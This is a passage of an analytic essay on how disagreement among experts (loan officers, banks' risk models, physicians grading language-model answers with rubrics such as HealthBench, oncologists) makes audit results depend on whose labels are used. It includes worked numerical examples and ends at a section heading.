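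Cole and colleagues report no kappa, but their regressions give a rough upper limit on agreement. The loan, the officer, the pay scheme and the timing together explain 64% of the variation in the overall ratings. Only the part due to the loan makes officers' ratings rise and fall together, so the correlation between two officers' ratings of the same loans can't be much above 0.64 and may be far lower. The other 36% is mostly pattern and occasion noise, because the analysis already accounts for each officer's average strictness. The figures are almost the same for the criteria on personal and management risk (64%) and on business and financial risk (63%). There are no comparable figures for the 15 individual criteria, which are the closest thing in the experiment to the concepts in an audit.

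### How pay moves the threshold

The researchers also paid the officers for their decisions, under randomly assigned schemes. The table gives the payment per file in rupees. For comparison, the typical officer earned about 125 rupees an hour.

| Scheme | Approved, then repaid | Approved, then defaulted | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 |
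| Origination bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An officer who cared only about the money would use a different risk threshold under each scheme. If p is the chance of default, approving a loan under the baseline pays 20 × (1 − p) rupees on average, which is more than the 10 rupees for refusing whenever p is below 50%. Under the high-powered scheme, approval pays 50 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is positive only if p is below 33%. Under the origination bonus, approval always pays more. If two such officers both put the risk at 40%, the one paid under the baseline would therefore approve the loan and the one paid under the high-powered scheme would refuse it.

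Real officers responded less than this. They approved 71% of loans under the baseline and about 8 percentage points more under the origination bonus. The high-powered scheme reduced approvals by at most 4 points.

Cole and colleagues also conclude that officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive pay, even though nobody's pay depended on the ratings. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for an effect on approvals. Ratings were 0.144 standard deviations more favourable under the origination bonus than under the baseline, a difference that is significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual loans and officers, the effect fell to 0.006. This second estimate is more precise, and it makes an effect above 0.1 unlikely. They mention distortions of up to 0.3 standard deviations, but their main results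 for these three schemes include nothing that large. The effect on approvals was about 8 points in both analyses.

Auditors who use a bank's past approvals as labels for "acceptable risk" may be measuring the effects of its bonus scheme. Pay also affects lending outside experiments with small payments. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2013) studied a large bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Originations rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and the likelihood of default by 28%. A model trained on those officers' approvals would learn a laxer standard than one trained on their salaried colleagues' approvals, and each would look accurate when tested against its own group's approvals.

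### Strict and lenient examiners

Bank records usually don't show whether an officer is strict or just happens to see weak applicants. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, found a British lender whose procedure makes it possible to tell. It lends a few hundred pounds at a time, at annual interest rates of around 600%. Its branches assign first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation. If the applicant is an immigrant, the rotation includes only examiners of the same nationality. Examiners can approve or refuse a loan but can't change its size or price.

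Across 254 examiners and 45,507 applications, applicants assigned to the most lenient examiner were 36 percentage points more likely to take out a loan than those assigned to the strictest. This gap overstates the real difference. With about 179 applications per examiner, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between examiners, and the measured standard deviation was 4.7. Dobbie and colleagues' results also suggest that the gap is overstated, since applicants assigned to an examiner with a measured leniency 10 points higher were only 7.2 points more likely to take out a loan. Most examiners were probably within a few points of each other, but a few were much stricter or more lenient.

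The researchers used these differences to study applicants on the borderline. Suppose a strict examiner lends to 60 of 100 applicants and the loans earn £12,000, while a lenient one lends to 70 of 100 similar applicants and the loans earn £15,000. The ten extra borrowers brought in £3,000, or £300 each. If examiners hold two groups to the same standard, borderline applicants from both groups should be equally profitable. If borderline immigrants are more profitable than borderline native-born applicants, examiners have been holding immigrants to a higher standard.

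The answer depended on what "doing well" meant. The table compares borderline applicants, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in default on the first loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigrants and native-born | £570 (£230 to £910) | −2.5 points (−25 to 20) |
| Older and younger | £348 (£28 to £668) | −14.4 points (−35 to 6) |
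| Women and men | −£10 (−£262 to £241) | −8.3 points (−32 to 15) |

Examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants when bias is measured by profit, but none of the differences is statistically significant when it is measured by default. Dobbie and colleagues explain this by the examiners' bonus, which rises with the number of loans and falls with early defaults. The company makes most of its profit later, when customers borrow again or top up their loans. Immigrants and older customers were more likely to default early than other customers who were equally profitable in the long run, so examiners who looked only at early defaults turned away profitable customers.

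The default column is weak evidence of fairness, because its intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a substantial bias. A comparison with a machine-learning model supports the explanation better. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth. Their default rate was 2.3 points lower, but the company also earned £29 less per applicant. If it had used the model's predictions of profit to refuse the same number, it would have earned £38 more. The stricter examiners were thus refusing some likely defaulters, but also profitable customers.

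An auditor checking a lending model for bias against immigrants would face the same choice. The model could pass if the reference label for "good borrower" is repayment of the first loan but fail if the label is long-run profit.

Dobbie and colleagues think that examiners differed mainly in their appetite for risk, not in how they read the information. If so, the examiners shared a concept of risk but set different thresholds. As evidence, the researchers report that examiners came close to the model in picking out likely defaulters, although the model could have cut defaults by 4.8 points and the examiners cut them by 2.3. Their method also assumes something similar, that a lenient examiner would accept everyone a strict one accepts. The researchers checked that examiners lenient towards one group were generally lenient towards others, but individual judgements within those groups could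 still conflict.

### Disagreement about what should count

Such conflicts do occur elsewhere. One Chinese state-owned bank randomly assigned each small-business application to a frontline manager and then to a loan officer. The manager scored the firm on several criteria, including its environmental record, and made a recommendation. The officer then made the decision. The bank had surveyed both groups about their attitudes to nature. The environmental score was the most important predictor of recommendations by the managers with the strongest environmental values, but it had no detectable effect on recommendations by those with the weakest.

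The loan officers then adjusted these judgements according to their own values. Those with weak environmental values tended to mark down firms with high environmental scores, while those with strong environmental values tended to mark down firms with low ones. For applicants with middling prospects, an environmental score one standard deviation higher went with a 15-point higher chance of approval from officers with strong environmental values, but a 5-point lower chance from those with weak ones.

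Both kinds of officer saw the same score but disagreed about whether a good environmental record makes a firm a better borrower, so a clearer definition of the score wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. An audit might report that a lending model gives this concept too much or too little weight, depending on which officers supplied the approvals.

Soft information, such as a loan officer's personal knowledge of a borrower, leaves even more room for disagreement. Some economists argue that this knowledge improves lending decisions, while others expect biases to distort how people interpret non-numerical information. *Making Sense of Soft Information* investigates the second possibility at a large US federal credit union, where loan officers rely on relationships with borrowers and have considerable authority over decisions. An auditor can't easily recheck a judgement such as "reliable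 owner", because a second officer who reads the file hasn't met the owner. The officers in Cole and colleagues' experiment never met the applicants, so their ratings could differ only because they interpreted the same documents differently.

### Banks that rate the same borrower

Banks also disagree about credit risk, even when they use statistical models to estimate it. Several banks often share one large loan, known as a syndicated loan, and each estimates the risk separately. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the estimates of nine large US banks for 659 such loans. The median estimate of the chance that the borrower would default within a year was 0.36%. Half of all pairs of banks differed on the same loan by more than 0.17 percentage points, nearly half the median estimate, and over a tenth differed by more than one percentage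 point.

Only a few banks consistently gave higher or lower estimates of default than the others, so most of this disagreement was pattern noise. Estimates of how much a bank would lose after a default showed more level noise. The median loss estimate was 41% of the loan, but one bank's estimates averaged 12.8 points below those of the median bank and another's averaged 17.4 points above. Regulators use the estimates to set how much capital a bank must hold, so for identical loans, the bank with the highest loss estimates would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest.

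The nearest thing to a disputed concept label in the same data is each bank's report of whether the loan was "secured", meaning that the borrower had pledged assets as collateral. This should be a matter of record, but the banks disagreed on 93 of the 659 loans (14%). Most of the loans they agreed on were unsecured. Of the about 248 loans that at least one bank reported as secured, they disagreed on 38%. An audit of how a model treats secured loans would therefore depend heavily on which bank's records it used. Firestone and Rezende add that they don't know how reliable the labels are even where the banks agree.

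More recent data suggest that the disagreement over default has persisted. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) used reports that large banks made to the Federal Reserve between 2014 and 2025. For the same borrower at the same time, the median difference between the highest and lowest estimate was 0.51 percentage points, or about 90% of the median estimate. This is almost twice the gap in the earlier study, partly because the two studies measured the gap differently. The median number of banks reporting on a loan was three, and with three estimates the difference between the highest and lowest is always one and a half times the average gap between pairs.

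To find the source of the disagreement, Jin and colleagues also estimated how much weight each bank gave to a borrower's profitability, debt and size in its default estimates. Among transport companies, the weight on profitability varied about fourfold between banks, and each bank's weights changed little over time. The banks could therefore all agree that a company was "highly profitable" and still differ about its risk. The phrase "probability of default" can also refer to two different quantities, because some banks smooth their estimates over the economic cycle and others adjust them quickly to current conditions.

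These weights explain only part of the differences. On the shared loans, the estimates Jin and colleagues reconstructed for each bank correlated at about 0.35 with those the bank reported. The reported estimates seem to reflect what banks believed, since the most pessimistic lenders were more likely to leave the loan later.

### What repayment can settle

Repayment can serve as a later test of which expert was right, much as a biopsy does for melanoma, but lenders see it only for the loans they approve. If a lender approves the 60 safest-looking of 200 applicants with irregular incomes, and 6 of those 60 default, the default rate among borrowers is 10%. Had all 200 received loans, the rate could have been anything from 3% to 73%. An audit limited to approved loans can't show whether the lender or its model was wrong to refuse the other 140.

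*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of US mortgages, used two methods to estimate whether refused applicants would have defaulted. The first used their other debts. Refused applicants may still have car loans, for example, and among approved applicants, defaults on such loans were highly correlated with defaults on mortgages. The second method resembled Dobbie and colleagues' use of lenient examiners. Banks lend more freely just before regulators check how well they serve their local communities, so the extra borrowers in those periods show how borderline applicants perform. Neither method provides a label for each refused applicant, and the second provides no information about people far below the borderline.

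Blattner and Nelson also found that credit scores predicted later default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income applicants. Training separate models for each group hardly helped, because much of the difference came from sparse credit records. If auditors derive the label "high risk" from a credit score, the label will be less reliable for these applicants, and measured gaps will shrink by different amounts for different groups.

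Even complete repayment data can't settle most disputes between experts. If one bank puts the risk of default at 0.36% and another at 0.53%, the first expects about two defaults in 659 loans and the second expects three or four. Either result would be plausible under both estimates. Repayment can also be a poor way to rank officers. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, officers made the correct decision 65% of the time, but borrowers had repaid the loans in four of every six files, so an officer who approved everything would have been right at least 67% of the time.

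Repayment can test a prediction of default, but not whether a concept such as "stable income" was applied correctly. Suppose a fishing guide earns most of her money each summer. One loan officer calls her income stable because her yearly total has been the same for ten years, and another calls it unstable because she earns almost nothing in winter. If she repays the loan, that doesn't prove the second officer wrong about her income. Data on many seasonal workers could show which definition predicts default better, and a lender might sensibly adopt that one because it is more useful, but this wouldn't show that its label for her income is correct.

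Some credit models leave out whether borrowers repaid. At the bank in *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a scorecard gives each borrower a preliminary risk rating, and a loan officer reviews it and sets the final one. The researchers modelled how officers adjusted the ratings and deliberately ignored whether the loans defaulted. At best, such a model agrees with the officers, even where they all overlook the same things.

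### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders also attach concepts to decisions for legal reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to know why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state specific reasons, including the main ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. These duties apply whether an officer or a model makes the decision.

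The regulation includes a sample form with about two dozen reasons, which works as a ready-made concept vocabulary. It has the same faults as the lists in radiology. "Stable income" isn't on it, and the nearest entries, "temporary or irregular employment" and "unable to verify income", describe different problems. The fishing guide might fit the first, although she has had the same job for ten years. Other entries overlap. Unlike a fixed list of X-ray findings, the form lets lenders add their own reasons, and they have to do so if no entry matches the factor they used, because ticking the closest one doesn't satisfy the regulation.

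The official commentary also accepts more than one way to choose the main reasons from a scorecard. A lender can look for the factor on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 10 | 25 | 30 |
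| Existing debts | 12 | 30 | 28 |

The main reason an applicant falls short on a scorecard can depend on the comparison group, even when the applicant and the scorecard stay the same. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 18 on debts, so the main reason is debts. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 20 points short on income and 16 on debts, so the main reason is income.

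### One refusal, two main reasons

Loan officers can differ in a similar way. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month, already pays $1,200 a month on other debts, and asks for a loan that would cost another $600 a month. Her total payments would be $1,800, or 60% of her income. The lender refuses anyone whose total payments would exceed 45% of income, which is $1,350 for her.

Officer A gives the main reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", because the applicant already owes so much. Officer B chooses "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", because she could afford a smaller loan. Both reasons are on the sample form and fit the arithmetic. She would qualify if she cut her existing payments by $450, asked for a loan that cost $450 less a month, or earned $4,000. But the choice affects what she does next, since the first reason suggests paying off debts and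 the second suggests borrowing less.

Now auditors check the main reason a model gave for each of 100 refusals. They decide in advance that the model passes if its reason matches the officer's at least 80 times. The two officers disagree on 40 of the refusals, as they did on this one, and agree on the other 60.

| Type of refusal | Number | Model matches Officer A | Model matches Officer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
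| Clear reason, such as missed payments | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Total payments too high | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| All refusals | 100 | 90 | 58 |

The same model passes easily with officer A's labels and fails badly with officer B's, though neither officer has made a mistake.

The auditors could accept either officer's reason, which would give 94 matches. This is a fairer test of the model, but it could hide unequal treatment. If the model generated advice to borrow less for men and advice to pay off debts for women with the same finances, the auditors would count every one of those reasons as correct. To catch this, they would also have to compare the reasons given to similar applicants.

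Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe the factors it actually considered or scored, so auditors need to examine the model directly as well as compare its reasons with officers' judgements. They can raise the applicant's income to $4,000, change nothing else and run the model again. If it now approves the loan, income mattered to the decision. They can then restore her original income and lower her existing payments by $450. A model that applies the 45% rule would approve her both times, which supports both officers' reasons and doesn't favour either. A model that used only existing debts would still refuse her at the higher income, so "income insufficient" would be a false explanation of its decision, however many officers would have chosen it.

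## Physicians grading the answers of language models

An answer to a medical question can succeed or fail in many ways, so physicians who grade language models often use a rubric, a list of criteria that each describe one thing an answer should or shouldn't do. The best-known example of this approach is HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025.

A rubric criterion, such as "Tells the user to call an ambulance", is a concept that describes a model's output. The rubric is the concept vocabulary, and a physician's verdict of "met" or "not met" is a concept label. These labels matter more here than in the earlier audits. A biopsy can show whether a model diagnosed a mole correctly even if dermatologists disagree about the mole's border, but physicians who disagree about a criterion also disagree about the model's score, because the score is based on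 their verdicts.

HealthBench assigns points to each criterion, with negative points for criteria that describe errors or dangerous advice. An answer's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. For example, if a user describes chest pain and the model replies, "Call an ambulance and let the crew take you in," the answer could earn points under a criterion that rewards advising emergency care.

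| Criterion | Points | Physician A | Physician B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 9 | Met | Met |
| Warns the user not to drive | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about other symptoms | 5 | Not met | Not met |
| Suggests waiting for the pain to pass | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 15/20 = 0.75 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

Physician A thinks the reply implies that the user shouldn't drive, but physician B wants an explicit warning. That one disagreement changes the score by 0.30.

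In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare and had two physicians grade an answer to each. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both judged (kappa 0.51), and their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average.

Physicians can also disagree when they write the criteria. HealthBench merged rubrics from several physicians, and Hisada and colleagues found contradictions in the result. In a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion awards 7 points for suggesting that a tired patient could split or skip a dose of her antidepressant. Another deducts 10 points for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. Two physicians could agree that an answer meets both criteria, so agreement statistics would not reveal the conflict.

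### Repeated gradings in HealthBench

HealthBench also includes 29,511 cases in which more than one physician judged the same answer on the same criterion. These cases contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and use 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

As with rare findings on X-rays, physicians agreed less often on the less common label than they did overall. They chose "met" 77% of the time. If every case had two graders, as most did, both would have chosen "met" in about 66% of cases and "not met" in about 12%. When one physician chose "not met", the other would therefore have agreed only about half the time. Kappa would have been a little under 0.4.

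### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas used a variance decomposition to look for the sources of disagreement. They recorded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then estimated how much of the variation in the labels came from the physician and how much from the criterion. If some physicians marked almost every criterion "met" and others almost none, differences between physicians would account for most of the variation.

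| Source | Share of variation |
| --- | --- |
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The physician's share reflects general strictness, or level noise. It is small, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often physicians choose "met". If one physician graded all of one model's answers and another graded all of a second model's, strictness alone would typically separate the models' scores by about 7 points.

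The criterion's share mostly reflects that models meet some criteria more often than others. But the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those about seeking context. Removing a few bad criteria would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remainder as pattern and occasion noise, but it also includes differences between the answers themselves, because the model has no separate term for them. If physicians always agreed and half of all answers met each criterion, neither the physician nor the criterion would help to predict a label, so all the variation would fall into the remainder even though nobody disagreed.

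The disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With labels of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree:

0.22 / 2 = 0.11

Disagreement about particular cases, excluding the physicians' general strictness, accounts for about 59% of the total variance of 0.18, and real differences between answers account for about 23%. The main finding holds after this correction because general strictness makes up only about 4% of the disagreement. But the 81.8% figure overstates how much physicians disagree.

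Some physicians may also interpret particular criteria in their own way. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, the share of variation attributed to the criterion fell by half. If the new term accounts for the other half, these personal interpretations explain about 8% of all variation, three times as much as physicians' general strictness.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

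Few other features helped predict disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 medical specialties and found no pair that differed reliably. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than guessing.

The clearest result came from labels that physicians had given some of the conversations in a separate exercise. These labels distinguish uncertainty that more information could resolve from uncertainty in medicine itself. For example, a user might ask about a painkiller without mentioning that they are pregnant, or ask about a treatment for which the evidence is mixed.

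| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | Comparison group |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians disagreed much more when the user had left out important information, but no more than usual when the medical question was uncertain. One possible reason is that physicians who know the evidence is divided can agree that a good answer should say so. When information is missing, physicians have to decide whether the model should have asked for it or given general advice.

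The type of conversation explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas take this as a sign that better-designed conversations would remove little of the disagreement, but the same table suggests that the reduction could be larger. If disagreement in the third group fell to 13.2%, the total number of disagreements would drop by 31%, from about 1,640 to 1,130.

That estimate assumes that the missing information causes the extra disagreement. But the criteria may be partly responsible, because HealthBench uses different ones for different types of conversation. Physicians may find it harder to judge whether an answer asks for enough context than whether it gives a correct fact.

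### Is the limit on agreement structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the ceiling on agreement is "largely structural", mainly because the features they tested explain so little. However, no feature could explain all the disagreement in these data, because two physicians chosen at random still agree half the time when physicians as a whole are evenly split on a case. Even a perfect measure of how divided physicians are would explain only a little over a third of the variation in whether two graders disagree. An explained share of 3.4% is still low, but it should be compared with that maximum rather than with 100%.

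In the data, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physician graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so it is also impossible to distinguish lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency and careless mistakes.

Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this gap and suggest that inconsistency within individual physicians could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of borderline breast biopsies. It is not known whether physicians are equally inconsistent when they grade written answers. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to regrade answers, but each regraded only six, too few to answer the question.

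The study's main experiment shows that agreement depends on how researchers set up the grading. The physicians judged answers to patients' questions both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The table gives a version of kappa that, like the adjusted kappa for chest X-rays, assumes the same chance agreement for every concept. Its ranges come from two ways of processing the sentence ratings.

| Concept | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
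| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Agreement on relevance fell sharply when physicians judged single sentences. Agreement on correctness rose, but the rise is less impressive because physicians rated nearly all the content as correct. Agreement on risks was low in both formats, probably because physicians had to notice what an answer left out.

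Agreement also varies widely between studies. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.61 between physicians who judged whether answers were correct. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), individual physicians' agreement with a reference based on their colleagues' labels averaged 0.81. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but physicians can agree more than they did in HealthBench. HealthBench's ceiling may be partly due to its own criteria and conversations.

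### Two oncologists and missing information

Missing information also divided the experts in a smaller study of cancer treatment. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases to test AI systems that check treatment recommendations. Each recommendation is meant to match a drug to the mutations in a patient's tumour. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the reference labels.

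Oncologist A matched all 50 reference labels. Oncologist B matched 34, with a kappa of 0.553 against both the reference labels and A's labels.

| Reference label | Meaning | Matched by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported | The evidence doesn't support the treatment | 19 of 20 |
| Partially supported | The treatment makes sense, but the patient's condition calls for a review | 8 of 10 |
| Supported | The evidence supports the treatment and nothing important is missing | 6 of 10 |
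| Insufficient information | A critical fact is missing | 1 of 10 |

Seven of the 16 disagreements were about missing information. Oncologist A followed the written definitions, which require information about the patient's general fitness and earlier treatments, while Oncologist B was willing to rely on the molecular evidence in the file. Three more disagreements involved crizotinib, an approved drug for one type of mutation. In those cases, the label depended on whether "supported" means that a drug is approved or that it is the best choice.

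A's perfect result shows that a specialist can apply the definitions consistently. Whether the definitions match good practice is a separate question, and training B to follow them would raise agreement without answering it. Agreement may be higher on ordinary cases, because the researchers chose 30 of the 50 cases from those on which AI systems had disagreed.

The disagreement affects some of the audit's findings more than others. Ashrafi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024 in eight configurations, all of which missed 83% to 100% of the "partially supported" cases. B accepted most of the reference labels in this category, so the finding has some support from both oncologists. The results for "insufficient information" are much less reliable, because a model that copied B's judgements exactly would be marked wrong on 90% of those cases.

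### Deciding whether a value is involved

Experts can agree on the direction of a concept and still disagree about whether it applies. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. One is whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. Each option has labels for whether it promotes, violates or is neutral towards four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice.

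The researchers use these labels to infer a model's priorities from its choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ wᵥ × (label of option 1 − label of option 2)

Here "promotes" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1, and wᵥ is the weight the model gives to value v. A model that keeps choosing the option that better protects autonomy will get a high weight for autonomy.

Eight physicians then relabelled the cases, with two or three on each. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of labels (Krippendorff's alpha 0.527). In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other didn't. The other 17% were direct contradictions between "promotes" and "violates". Independent physicians might agree less, since these eight had helped to write or approve the original cases.

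A neutral label can still change the weight that a set of decisions implies. Suppose everyone agrees that holding the patient violates autonomy. The two options then differ by 2 points if a physician says that discharge promotes autonomy, but by only 1 if the physician calls discharge neutral.

When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the results with the new labels, only 6 of 12 models kept the same top value, and only 2 kept the same order for all four values. The ranking of models by how closely their priorities matched those of a separate physician panel changed much less (rank correlation 0.79). An auditor could therefore identify with some confidence which models come closest to these physicians, but often couldn't determine a model's top value.

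### What a score means when graders disagree

A rubric score reflects how a particular group of graders judged a model's answers. In HealthBench's repeated gradings, answers would meet about 66% of criteria if both physicians had to agree that a criterion was met, and about 88% if one physician's approval were enough. A model can raise its score by giving better advice or by stating its advice explicitly enough that strict graders also accept it.

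Random differences between graders average out over many answers, but consistent strictness, like that of some Glasgow consultants, doesn't. The two physicians in the Japanese study differed by 0.235 on a typical answer. If those differences were random, their average scores over 79 conversations would differ by only about 0.03.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case. Two groups of physicians judged the same 82,500 pairs of answer and criterion, and marked 51.0% and 54.3% as met. GPT-5.1, the main automated grader, marked only 36.9%. Switching to a more lenient automated grader changed the models' scores more than their order, and four of the top five models stayed the same. It is therefore safer to claim that one model beats another than to claim that a model meets half the criteria.

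Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between the physician groups varied with the model whose answers they graded. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of agreement on "met" and on "not met". It ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2. Where agreement was low, the answers were often plausible but left out something important, such as when to seek emergency care. Different physicians graded different models, so some of the variation may come from the graders rather than the models.

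The rubric can affect a score even more than the grader does. Hisada and colleagues scored an answer about chest pain at 0.51 with a direct translation of the HealthBench rubric and 0.84 with a version adapted to Japan. The translated rubric called for Brazilian emergency numbers, but the answer correctly gave the Japanese one. Having more physicians apply the translated rubric would not have corrected the low score.

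### Automated graders that match physicians

Physicians can't grade every answer from every new model, so developers use language models as graders and check them against physicians. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' grades. By the rough figures above, two physicians would score about 0.68 against each other.

GPT-4.1's modest score cannot be due only to disagreement among the physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas consider the main cause. No grader can match both physicians when they give opposite labels, but one that matched them on every unanimous case and guessed on the rest would score about 0.84. GPT-4.1 scored lower, so it must also have differed from the physicians on many cases where they agreed.

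It is also easier than it sounds for an automated grader to match physicians as well as they match each other. In the Japanese study, the best automated grader scored 0.851, compared with 0.756 between the two physicians. But Hisada and colleagues compared the grader with final labels settled by a review team, and each physician with one fallible colleague. Measured against the final labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though this comparison favours them because their own labels helped determine the final ones.

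A similar problem affects *MedHELM* (2025), which tested a jury of language models. Borgohain and Mariathas cite its result that the jury agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43). The 0.47 compares the jury's average with the clinicians' average, while the 0.43 compares individual clinicians. Averages are less noisy, so the jury had an advantage. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses a fairer design, comparing each physician with a reference based on the others. The physicians averaged 0.904, and the automated grader scored 0.930 against the majority of all three physicians.

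A grader trained on physicians' labels can also learn the physicians' habits. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model on such labels and tested it against their two physician groups. The first group was mostly residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the second was more senior.

| Automated grader | Macro F1 with group 1 | Macro F1 with group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
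| After training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

Training improved the match with both groups, but more with the first. The choice of experts could matter much more where their definitions conflict. A grader trained to copy oncologist A would flag missing information in all ten relevant cancer cases, while one trained to copy oncologist B would flag it in only one. Developers could truthfully describe either grader as matching an expert.

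The grader can also inherit oversights that most physicians share, such as failing to notice a missing drug warning, much as a skin model can learn to miss redness on dark skin. Hisada and colleagues add that checking a grader against a rubric can't reveal errors the rubric doesn't cover.

An automated grader can reach the same verdict as a clinician while relying on different concepts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where both called a medical answer incomplete. Their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. For an answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the automated grader's was a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

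In the same study, DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to produce the reference labels for HealthBench, deciding which answers were complete according to the physicians' criteria. Other language models using the same criteria then appeared to do very well, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93. On a second dataset, where the reference labels came directly from clinicians and a language model had written the criteria, the same graders scored 0.50 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. DeLucia and colleagues excluded the HealthBench result from their main comparison because the test was circular.

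An automated grader's consistency can also hide cases on which physicians disagree. Hisada and colleagues ran their main grader three times, and any two runs agreed on 92% to 94% of criteria, even though the physicians had agreed on only 76%. When Chandak and colleagues had models make medical decisions rather than grade answers, the models usually gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and their recommendations varied no more on the dilemmas that divided physicians. Running a grader again is therefore unlikely to show an auditor where physicians would disagree.

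## Ways to report an audit when experts disagree

Auditors who collect labels from several experts have to decide how to report a result that may depend on whose labels they use.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses melanoma from photographs of moles. Auditors test it on 100 photographs with known biopsy results, and it gets 20 diagnoses wrong. They want to know whether it does worse on moles with an irregular border. Expert A labels 40 of the moles as having an irregular border, and Expert B gives 25 of those 40 the same label.

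| Who marked an irregular border | Photographs | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both experts | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Only A | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Neither | 60 | 8 | 13% |

With A's labels, the error rate is 12/40, or 30%, on irregular borders and 8/60, or 13.3%, on the rest, a gap of 16.7 points. With B's labels, the rates are 5/25 and 15/75, both 20%, so there is no gap. The two results differ only because A and B label 15 of the photographs differently.

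### Agreement by concept and subgroup

The experts agree on 85% of the photographs. Kappa is 0.67, which is "substantial" on the usual scale, and agreement on positives is 77%. These figures don't measure whether the disagreement affects the audit, because they don't depend on the classifier's errors. If the classifier had been wrong on 20% of each group in the table, kappa would still be 0.67, but the gap would be zero under either expert's labels.

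Agreement figures are more useful when auditors report them separately for each concept and each group of patients, such as those with light skin and those with dark skin.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both mark it | 20 | 5 |
| Only A marks it | 5 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 45 | 15 |
| Agreement on positives | 89% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The overall kappa of 0.67 describes neither group well. Any comparison of the classifier's performance on irregular borders across skin tones would depend heavily on which expert's labels the auditor used. Auditors should also compare how often the experts mark each concept in each group, as the odds ratios do for redness.

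### Repeating the audit for each expert

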